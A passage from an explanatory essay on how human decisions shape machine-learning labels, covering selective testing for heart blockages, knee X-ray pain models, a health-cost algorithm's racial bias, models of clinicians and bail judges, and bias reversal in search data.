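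When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the ECG recordings to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including every one of the highest-risk untested patients. If the ECG had been unrelated to the choice of whom to test, adding it should have raised some predictions, lowered others and left the average about the same. The average fell because untested patients tended to have more reassuring ECGs than tested patients who looked the same in the other data. The ECG may not account for the whole fall, because the new model also learned from untested patients' later heart problems and took the doctor's decision to test as an input. Still, doctors can see more than the ECG. A model that fills in the missing results treats the rest of what they see as irrelevant, and so counts their good decisions as errors.

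### What happened to the untested patients

Many consequences of an untreated blockage appear within weeks, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for three events in the 30 days after each visit: a delayed diagnosis of heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm, and death. To count a diagnosis of heart damage, they also required a raised level of troponin in the blood, because hospitals have financial reasons to record serious conditions and diagnostic codes alone might exaggerate how often the damage occurred. They used Social Security records to identify deaths outside the hospital.

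If the doctors had good private reasons to think that these patients were at low risk, few of the patients should have had such events. Emergency medicine has a benchmark for this, since widely used guidelines recommend considering a test when a group's 30-day rate exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, so testing everyone would make no sense, but it was 8.3% in the two highest of ten risk groups. Those two groups held less than 1% of the untested patients, and the highest, with a rate of 15.6%, contained fewer than 100 visits in the held-out data.

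Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined whether doctors had recognised the danger but considered these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. They had already excluded people aged 80 or over, people with a poor prognosis, and untested patients with signs of heart damage at the visit. The untested patients flagged by the model had an average age of 58.5, close to that of the tested patients, whereas patients with known reasons to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. Doctors also order an ECG for almost anyone with a suspected heart problem, including patients too frail for a stent, so the lack of an ECG suggests that they did not suspect one. Among untested high-risk patients, 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin measurement had an event within 30 days.

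The result for patients without an ECG is weaker than the one for patients without a troponin measurement. When the appendix divides patients into five risk groups instead of four, the rate for those without an ECG is 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so chance could explain its excess over 2%. The true rates could be higher, though, because the hospital's records would not show a heart attack treated at a competitor two blocks away.

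### Shifts that test more and shifts that test less

A high rate of heart problems among untested patients shows that they were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. Randomly testing some of them would show whether it does. Hospital staffing provides a rough substitute for random testing, because patients don't choose who is on duty when they arrive, and triage nurses influence who gets tested. One nurse might tell the doctor that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another might assume the weather is the cause and not mention it.

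Differences of this kind can recover missing outcomes. Suppose that two shifts see similar patients. One tests 20 in every 100 and finds 8 blockages, and the other tests 30 and finds 10. If the second shift tests everyone the first would have tested, its 10 extra tests found 2 blockages, a rate of 20%. The calculation requires no guess about Z, because Z is the same on average for both shifts. But it gives no information about the 70 patients whom neither shift would test. Researchers have used differences between bail judges in much the same way.

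Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the same reasoning to study survival. For each patient, they calculated the testing rate among everyone else on the shift, so that the patient's own condition didn't affect the measure. They then compared outcomes in the year after 123,289 first visits, adjusting for predicted risk and the time of the visit. More testing had no detectable effect on deaths overall. But in the highest-risk fifth of patients, mortality was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower among those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than among those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts.

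This comparison is valid only if shifts that test more often don't differ from other shifts in any other way that affects survival. Patients' age, sex, race and income were balanced across shifts, and their predicted risk differed very little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also argue that if those shifts gave better care in general, all patients should have benefited, not only those at high risk of a blockage. That argument is not conclusive, because high-risk patients had the most to gain from any improvement in care. About 7.7% of them died within a year, compared with 1.6% of all patients.

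The size of the effect is also uncertain, more so than its direction. On Monday evenings, doctors tested 19.9% of high-risk patients in the 10% of shifts with the most testing and 16.8% in the 10% with the least. If that three-point difference reduced deaths by 2.5 points, about four in five of the extra tests must have saved a life, which is implausible because fewer than half of the tests in this group led to treatment. With a different statistical model, the gap in testing is 26.5 points, which would mean about one life saved for every ten or eleven extra tests.

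Estimates of the number of missing tests vary even more. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's cautious estimate, 15.6% of the tests performed, comes from raising testing only in the highest-risk fifth of patients, and only to the rate of the shifts that tested most. Their upper estimate, 99.5%, assumes that tests would be as cost-effective in untested patients as in tested ones, which brings back part of the problem that comparing shifts was meant to solve. With the cautious figure, dropping the wasteful tests and adding the missing ones would reduce total testing by 47% and lower the cost per life year from $89,714 to $59,390.

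Testing less would not by itself achieve this. Low-testing shifts tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients than high-testing shifts did, but also 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients. Training a model on the decisions of doctors who test less would therefore lower its predictions without ranking patients any better. In a philosophical discussion of the study, Grote and Buchholz note that its ultimate aim is to base health policy on such individual decisions instead of on averages.

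### A model of the doctor beside a model of the risk

In the first version of the study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a separate "algorithm of the physician" to examine where the errors came from. In the revised version, they instead used a series of linear models, all trained on test results, with anywhere from a handful of recorded variables to 1,500. They measured how well each model's risk score predicted test results and how well it predicted the doctors' decisions to test.

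Test results were easiest to predict with 224 variables, while doctors' decisions to test were easiest to predict with only 49. The extra information in the larger model was strongly related to whether a test was positive, but had no detectable relation to whether the doctor ordered one. Doctors gave the 49 variables roughly the right weights. Their main shortcoming was neglecting many other variables that were each of minor importance but together were quite informative about risk. These findings apply only to the recorded data, and a doctor who ignores an old blood test may instead be paying attention to something unrecorded, such as the patient's face.

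Chest pain was a clear exception to the doctors' sensible weighting. Patients with chest pain have more blockages, but they were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than patients without it at the same predicted risk. To check for a pattern, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built risk scores from one type of information at a time. Doctors gave symptoms, and to a lesser extent age and other demographics, more weight than their relation to risk justified, and gave past laboratory results and vital signs too little.

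The excess was concentrated in symptoms that are typical of heart attacks. For a symptom M, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared its frequency in patients with and without a blockage, P(M | blockage) / P(M | no blockage). They suggest that doctors inflate the true probability of a blockage given the symptom when this ratio is high, because the symptom brings a heart attack to mind. The appendix approximates the ratio by dividing a symptom's frequency among patients with blockages by its frequency overall, which gives 9.3 for chest pain and 0.34 for nausea.

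Some of doctors' attention to chest pain may have been justified. Among tested patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain tested positive about 3 percentage points more often, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

### Other hospitals and other diseases

All of these results come from one hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on more than four million emergency visits by patients with Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people. By the same threshold, 52.6% of tests were wasteful, and the missing tests amounted to at least 17.9% of those performed. The best predictions of doctors' decisions again used far fewer variables (21) than the best predictions of test results (299). But insurance claims don't include ECGs or troponin levels, so the researchers could not confirm the diagnoses or check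 whether doctors had suspected a heart problem. This analysis is stronger evidence of over-testing than of under-testing.

UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed* describes a more reassuring study of 1.5 million Medicare patients with cardiovascular emergencies. Daniel Waxman and his colleagues counted how often emergency rooms had sent these patients home shortly before the diagnosis. To allow for coincidence, they checked how often the same people had visited for other problems at earlier times. They concluded that doctors had missed fewer than one emergency in 20. This is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 91.6%, but it doesn't rule out the under-testing that Mullainathan and Obermeyer found. Waxman's count includes only people who were eventually diagnosed, so it leaves out anyone who died without a diagnosis. It also measures missed emergencies, but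 a test can be worth ordering even if it will probably come back negative.

Researchers have also looked back from later diagnoses to find missed strokes. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014) examined stroke admissions in nine American states and searched for emergency visits in the previous 30 days that had ended with the patient going home. Physician's Weekly reported that up to 12.7% of the stroke patients may have been misdiagnosed at such a visit. As with heart attacks, patients who were not typical cases were at the greatest risk of being missed. Many had come in with dizziness or headaches, and people under 45 were about seven times more likely to be sent home with a wrong diagnosis.

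*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) uses this kind of hindsight to judge testing decisions in Florida. Later evidence can reveal strokes that doctors missed at first, so untested patients can be labeled as well as tested ones, and doctors' decisions can be compared with a model's predictions of stroke risk. The paper finds that doctors miss strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they test Black patients less. A model trained on first-visit diagnoses would learn this disparity. Hindsight corrects it only for patients whose later records show evidence of the missed stroke.

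## Knee X-rays and health costs, where a new label changed the result

Correcting a label with hindsight means waiting, but sometimes the dataset already contains a better label than the one developers usually choose. Two studies, both co-written by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, changed the label and measured the effect. One replaced radiologists' grades of knee X-rays with patients' own reports of pain, and the other replaced health costs with measures of illness.

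### The radiologists' grade

Radiologists rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease, with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. It runs from 0 (no sign of disease on the X-ray) to 4 (severe disease) and reflects features such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The scale dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British populations.

The grade radiologists give a knee X-ray is only loosely related to pain. Many people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and many whose X-rays look normal feel a lot. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients, and the difference hardly shrinks when researchers compare people with the same grade. Many researchers have looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. That makes sense only if the grade reflects everything in the knee that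 causes pain. If radiologists overlook a source of pain that is more common among Black patients, the pain will seem to come from outside the knee, and a model trained to reproduce the grade will miss the source too. The mistake would affect treatment, because surgery and physical therapy address causes inside the knee, while psychosocial care addresses causes outside it.

### Training on the patient's pain

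In 2021, Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested this with data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants regularly answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. Their answers were scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. Pierson's team trained a neural network that took only the X-ray as input, using 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others.

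The team kept the radiologists' readings as a secondary target. Besides pain, the network had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded. Training minimised

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ · Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the reported pain, the Cⱼ are the radiologists' readings, the hats mark predictions, and λ sets how much the readings count. The readings were there to steer the network towards medically meaningful features, but the team chose λ and the other settings by how well the network predicted pain.

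To find out how much of the racial gap each severity measure accounted for, they fitted

pain score = a + g · Black + s · severity

in which g is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe. They did the same for income and education.

| Lower-scoring group | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's score |
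|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| No college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%) and the network for 43% (33% to 56%). Human readings accounted for little of the gap even with better images. Among the roughly one-fifth of observations that also had an MRI scan, the radiologists' MRI readings accounted for 2% of the gap and the network for 52%.

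To check that their method worked, the team also trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grade. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade (an R² of 0.87), while the pain network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain. The grade network was far better by this usual measure of success, but even a perfect copy of the grade would have left 91% of the racial gap unexplained.

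### Had the network learned something else?

The network's score is continuous and the grade has only five levels, so Pierson's team tested whether the score was just a finer version of the grade by sorting the scores into five bins of the same sizes as the grades. The binned score still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, and it agreed with the grade on only 49% of knees. The network also did more than reweight familiar features. Radiologists' readings of 19 features together explained 73% of the variation in its scores, but adjusting for them did not weaken the relation between the scores and pain.

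The network might also have picked up image artifacts, such as marks that identify the clinic. The researchers masked one part of an image at a time and found that the predictions depended mainly on the joint and its surroundings. They also trained networks on four of the study's five sites and tested them on the fifth. On average, these networks' predictions accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The drop from 43% could mean that part of the original result was specific to the sites, although these networks also had less training data.

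Race is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans. *Reading Race* (2021) included X-rays of hands. A network that recognised Black patients could predict more pain for them without detecting anything wrong with their knees. Adjusting for its score would then automatically shrink the racial gap in pain.

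Pierson's team found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, with its coefficient falling only from 0.94 to 0.83. It also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among non-Black patients. The network had clearly learned something besides race, but its score could also reflect race, and these checks don't show how much of the 43% came from each.

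Another of their experiments provides better evidence, although they ran it to test whether diverse training data mattered. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times as much. Nearly half of the effect therefore remained when the network could not learn a link between race and pain. The rest could come from causes of pain that are rare in other patients' knees, or from race itself.

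### Objections to pain as a label

Reported pain is also a human judgment. Price, Adleberg and colleagues (2024) caution in *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* that psychosocial factors and cultural background influence pain scores. The scores are also noisy. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) state in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* that one person's score on this questionnaire must change by at least 20 points before the change clearly exceeds measurement error, and 20 points is about twice the racial gap.

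With thousands of knees, this noise matters less than a way of reporting pain that a whole group shares. But the network could learn such a habit only if something in the X-ray correlated with it, which again raises the question of whether the network recognises race. There is also some evidence that the network detects a lasting problem. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose network scores were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. And no other measurement is closer to pain itself than patients' own reports. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in osteoarthritis pain and had no part in the research, argued in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that X-rays will never match the experience of pain perfectly, however they are scored.

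The network's R² of 0.16 is higher than the grade's 0.10 but still low, so the score is a poor basis for telling a particular patient how much a knee ought to hurt. The low R² doesn't undermine the finding about the gap, because a score can explain an average difference between groups while predicting individuals badly. No one knows which features the network uses, because the masking experiment shows only where they are in the image.

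Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, went further in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), saying "The pain is in the knee." Some of it probably is, but 57% of the racial gap in pain remained after adjusting for the network's score. That part could come from outside the knee or from damage that an X-ray doesn't show.

### Replication, and the grade's role in surgery

Hill and colleagues repeated part of the work by training their own networks on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Their model predicted pain with an R² of 0.14 and identified 56% of the knees that radiologists had graded 0 but in which patients reported substantial pain. This supports the claim that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade omits. Hill and colleagues did not independently replicate the racial finding, because they used patients from the same study and did not analyse the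 results by race.

Pierson's team called for validation in other populations, and Price and colleagues have since assembled suitable data on 83,011 patients at Emory's hospitals, 40% of them Black. Average knee pain on a scale from 0 to 10 was 4.7 for Black patients and 3.6 for White patients. Their paper describes the dataset but doesn't test whether a network can explain that difference. The grades in the dataset come from a model trained to imitate human graders, which matched them 76% of the time on other X-rays. Without new readings by radiologists, such a test would compare the network with that model rather than with human graders.

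The grade still affects who gets surgery. Several American insurers require a grade of 3 or 4 before they approve a knee replacement, according to RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*. Pierson's team simulated a similar rule, which required severe pain and a grade of at least 3, and found that 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, and classed the same total number of knees as severe, the figure rose to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide. They also knew of no trial showing that the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks, so it is unclear whether the newly eligible patients would do well.

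Some commercial software is designed to make the existing grade more consistent. RSNA describes a study in which 11 radiologists and orthopedists graded 225 X-rays with and without an AI tool, and their agreement rose from moderate to strong when they used it. The study judged accuracy by the majority vote of three other radiologists. More consistent grading makes two patients with similar X-rays more likely to get the same answer from an insurer, but it doesn't help a patient whose pain comes from something the grade leaves out.

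### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

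A year's medical costs depend on many people's decisions. The patient has to get time off work, find transport and trust the doctor enough to go. The doctor has to order the test, refer the patient to a specialist or recommend the operation. If any of this doesn't happen, the patient costs less and looks healthier in the data. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

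The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs themselves understated how ill Black patients were.

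Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
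| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. But such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money.

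The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a working model would have to predict.

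The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' own choices did much less to correct the disparity. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

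### Measurements that bypass the decider

A new label removes the errors of the people who made the original decisions only if it doesn't depend on their judgment. The knee pain scores don't depend on radiologists' judgment because they came from the patients. The Osteoarthritis Initiative asked participants about both knees at scheduled visits, whether or not a radiologist saw anything wrong. Collecting the scores this way required a study that lasted years and involved thousands of volunteers.

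A count of chronic conditions only partly meets that requirement. Like the recorded strokes in the emergency room, it includes only what doctors diagnosed, so the barriers that lower a patient's costs can also leave illnesses uncounted. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the model trained on chronic conditions still underestimates their needs, and the 26.7% figure is too low. Blood pressure and blood sugar depend less on human judgment, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had worse readings on both than White patients with the same score. But these readings exist only for people who came in and were tested. Some labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, may be impossible to measure without human judgment.

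## Bail judges, and models of judges that outperform them

Even when human judgments are the only labels available, a model trained on them can be more accurate than the person it copies. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) attributes this to consistency. Clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge identical cases differently on different days. A formula fitted to a clinician's past judgments keeps much of the clinician's strategy but gives identical cases the same answer every time.

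Goldberg tested this on judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each read 861 patients' profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated them from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed about half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the profile's 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how strongly the psychologists' ratings and their models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses.

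| | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The model beat the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. The models still won 72% of the comparisons when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest.

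Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments worked better than modeling one psychologist, and modeling the average brought no further gain. This makes sense if the models do better because they remove noise, since averaging had already removed most of it. Neither method reached 0.46, because neither corrects errors the psychologists share. The diagnoses were also clinicians' judgments, so strictly speaking, the models were better at predicting what other clinicians decided.

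### When a model beats the judge it copies

The lens model equation, which Goldberg took from earlier work on judgment, shows when to expect this result:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Re measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth from the recorded information, and Rs is the same measure for the judgments. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, so it is positive when the judge tends to depart from their own formula in the right direction.

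The equation comes from splitting the truth and the judgment each into a part that is linear in the recorded information and a remainder. If the truth and the judgment each have a variance of 1, the linear parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). The linear parts don't correlate with the remainders, so r is the sum of one term for the linear parts and one for the remainders.

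A linear model of the judge follows its own formula exactly. Its Rs is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G·Re. It therefore beats the judge when

G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by not following the formula consistently, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from useful departures. Suppose Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and G = 0.9. The model scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If C is 0.05, the judge scores 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41, so the model should replace the judge. If C is 0.4, the judge scores 0.38 + 0.23 = 0.61 and should stay. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.28.

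C can be positive because the judge has private information or combines the recorded information in a useful nonlinear way. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the profiles, so they had no private information. Their C averaged only 0.08, although they believed that reading a profile depended on complex patterns among the scores. In one of the seven groups of patients, C was 0.19 and G was only 0.24, and the typical psychologist outperformed the typical model by 0.20 to 0.13.

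Goldberg found no relation between how closely psychologists followed a formula (Rs) and how accurate they were, so someone who didn't know the actual diagnoses could not have used Rs alone to pick out the best psychologist.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind, covering 52 tasks from medical diagnosis to sales forecasts. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 tasks, and its correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts included zero. After correcting for measurement error in a subset of the tasks, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated a larger average gain of 0.23, and the gain over experts then exceeded the gain over novices. The evidence for a modest average advantage is good,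 but the size of the gain over experts remains uncertain.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Bail judges have plenty of private information, since they see the defendant in court. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law tells judges to base this decision only on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, collected data on 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013, and set about a quarter of them aside for a final check. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the main analysis, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The defendants who were jailed have no recorded outcome, which makes this another case of selective labels.

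The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict failure to appear, using age, the current charge and the criminal record but not race. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it but been so reluctant to jail people that they jailed only those who were even riskier.

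Differences between judges help to separate these explanations. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had differed only in jailing people at a lower level of predicted risk, all its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest were of people at lower predicted risk, so the judges and the model ranked defendants differently.

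To test whether the model or the judges ranked defendants better, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges. They removed those with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges, then counted the missed court dates among those who remained. Because all of these defendants had actually been released, the researchers knew whether each one had missed court. At the stricter judges' release rate, the model's choices cut missed court dates by 20.1%, compared with 9.9% for the judges' own choices.

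The comparison would be unfair if the lenient judges were unusually good at using private information, since their skill would be credited to the model. In that case, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on the lenient judges' cases and applying it to defendants whom the other judges had released, and its predictions matched what those defendants did.

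Differences between judges, like differences between hospital shifts, only partly remedy selective labels, because they provide no information about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

### How much better could the decisions be?

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the model make every decision. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so here the researchers did have to guess outcomes. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, missed court dates fell by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by about 42% with the same number of missed court dates.

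The same assumption failed badly for heart attacks, but it is less dangerous here because far fewer outcomes were missing. Judges released almost three quarters of defendants, whereas the emergency doctors tested very few patients. Most of the simulated reduction in missed court dates also came from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes were on record. Kleinberg and colleagues then assumed the worst case, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. In that simulation, using the model could still cut either missed court dates by about 14% or the number of people in jail by about 19%.

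The researchers also simulated the model's effects on violence and racial fairness, two concerns that might give a judge good reason to depart from it. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court reduced re-arrests for violent crimes by 15%. The racial makeup of the jail population stayed almost the same, with Black and Hispanic people making up 90.1% under the model and 88.9% under the judges, and the researchers could lower that share with little increase in missed court dates. The simulations assume that judges would follow every recommendation.

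### A model trained only on the judges' decisions

The risk model was trained on defendants' behavior, so its success does not show that a model that copies judges can outperform them. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, without any data on what defendants did afterwards. They then repeated the comparison, this time choosing for jail the defendants with the highest predicted chance of being jailed by a judge.

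| Who chose the extra people to jail | Fall in missed court dates with 6.6 points more jailing | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of defendants' risk | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of the judges used less information than the judges had and was trained only on their decisions, but it still made better choices. In terms of the lens model equation, the judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained by departing from their usual practice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that judges treated things like their own mood or a defendant's appearance as informative. The emergency doctors, by contrast, made good use of the ECG.

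A model trained on many judges might outperform them just by averaging their opinions, as Goldberg's panel did. The researchers therefore trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the actual decisions, so removing one person's inconsistency was enough to improve on them. Similar averaging may help explain why some models outplay the chess players they imitate.

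Still, the model of the judges achieved only half of the possible reduction in jailing and about a third of the possible extra reduction in missed court dates. Achieving the rest required data on what defendants did, because the model had also learned the judges' consistent errors.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 151,461 felony cases from 40 large American counties. In the simulation with the same release rate as the judges, the model of risk reduced crime (here missed court dates or re-arrests) by 18.8%. The model of the judges again did better than the judges but worse than the model of risk.

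### Judges who override an algorithm

Averages across judges can hide some whose private information improves their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but can override the recommendation. It compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who differed from the algorithm only in preferring to release more people would match its misconduct rate.

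On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random whom to override. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm, and generally also reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. These figures depend on an estimate of misconduct among people whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues made that estimate by extrapolating the trend across judges with different release rates.

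They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded information. The skilled judges did better than this model and the others did worse, as the lens model equation predicts for judges with a high and a low C respectively. Both groups used the recorded information in much the same way, so they seem to differ in how they used everything else. For example, after someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants, while the skilled judges largely ignored such events.

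Replacing every judge with a model of their decisions would therefore help in most courtrooms and do harm in a few. Those few are hard to identify without data on outcomes. Skilled judges had similar demographics, politics and experience to the rest, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because the 20% is a minimum and counts judges who make systematic errors rather than comparing each judge with an algorithm.

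### When bias passes into the model

Removing noise doesn't help if a judge is consistently harsher on one group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on such a judge's cases can be more lenient toward that group. In the paper's main example, police officers search a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and biased officers accept a lower chance when the pedestrian is Black. The officers can see behavior that the data doesn't record.

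Suppose a group contains equal numbers of three kinds of people, who look the same in the data but different to an officer. Their chances of carrying contraband are 5%, 20% and 50%, so the group's true rate is 25%. A model could learn any of three quantities about the group, and each depends on how readily officers search its members.

| Officers search anyone whose chance is above | Share searched | Carrying, among those searched | Found carrying, with the unsearched counted as zero |
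|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 67% | 35% | 23% |
| 0% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose that Black and white pedestrians have the same mix of people, but officers use the 10% threshold for Black pedestrians and the 30% threshold for white ones. A model of the officers' decisions rates Black pedestrians as twice as suspicious, at 67% to 33%. A model of what the searches found, trained only on people who were searched, rates them as less risky, at 35% to 50%. Officers who search a group on less suspicion find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, and the model attributes the lower rate to the group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If people who weren't searched are counted as carrying nothing, the model again reproduces the officers' bias, at 23% to 17%. The chest pain and nausea patients in the hypothetical hospital followed the same pattern.

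Rambachan and Roth prove that these directions hold in general under their assumptions. Adding independent random noise to the officers' estimates does not change them, though for bias reversal the noise must also meet a technical condition. They also ran a simulation with data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, including more than 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and selectively deleted searches to create different degrees of bias. As the simulated officers became more biased, training on search results put fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while training on either of the other two labels put more there.

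Bias reversal does not make the model accurate. In the example, 35% and 50% are both too high. In hiring, a manager who is prejudiced against a group hires only its strongest applicants, so a model trained on employees' performance overrates the group's other applicants. Greater prejudice makes this error larger.

The result also depends on how the bias works. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers apply a different threshold to each group but rank people correctly within it, apart from noise, and that they record what they find honestly. If officers plant evidence or ignore it, the recorded outcome is itself a biased label. The main result also requires that the model's inputs include each person's race, or other data from which it can be inferred. Otherwise the effect can be in either direction.

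### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

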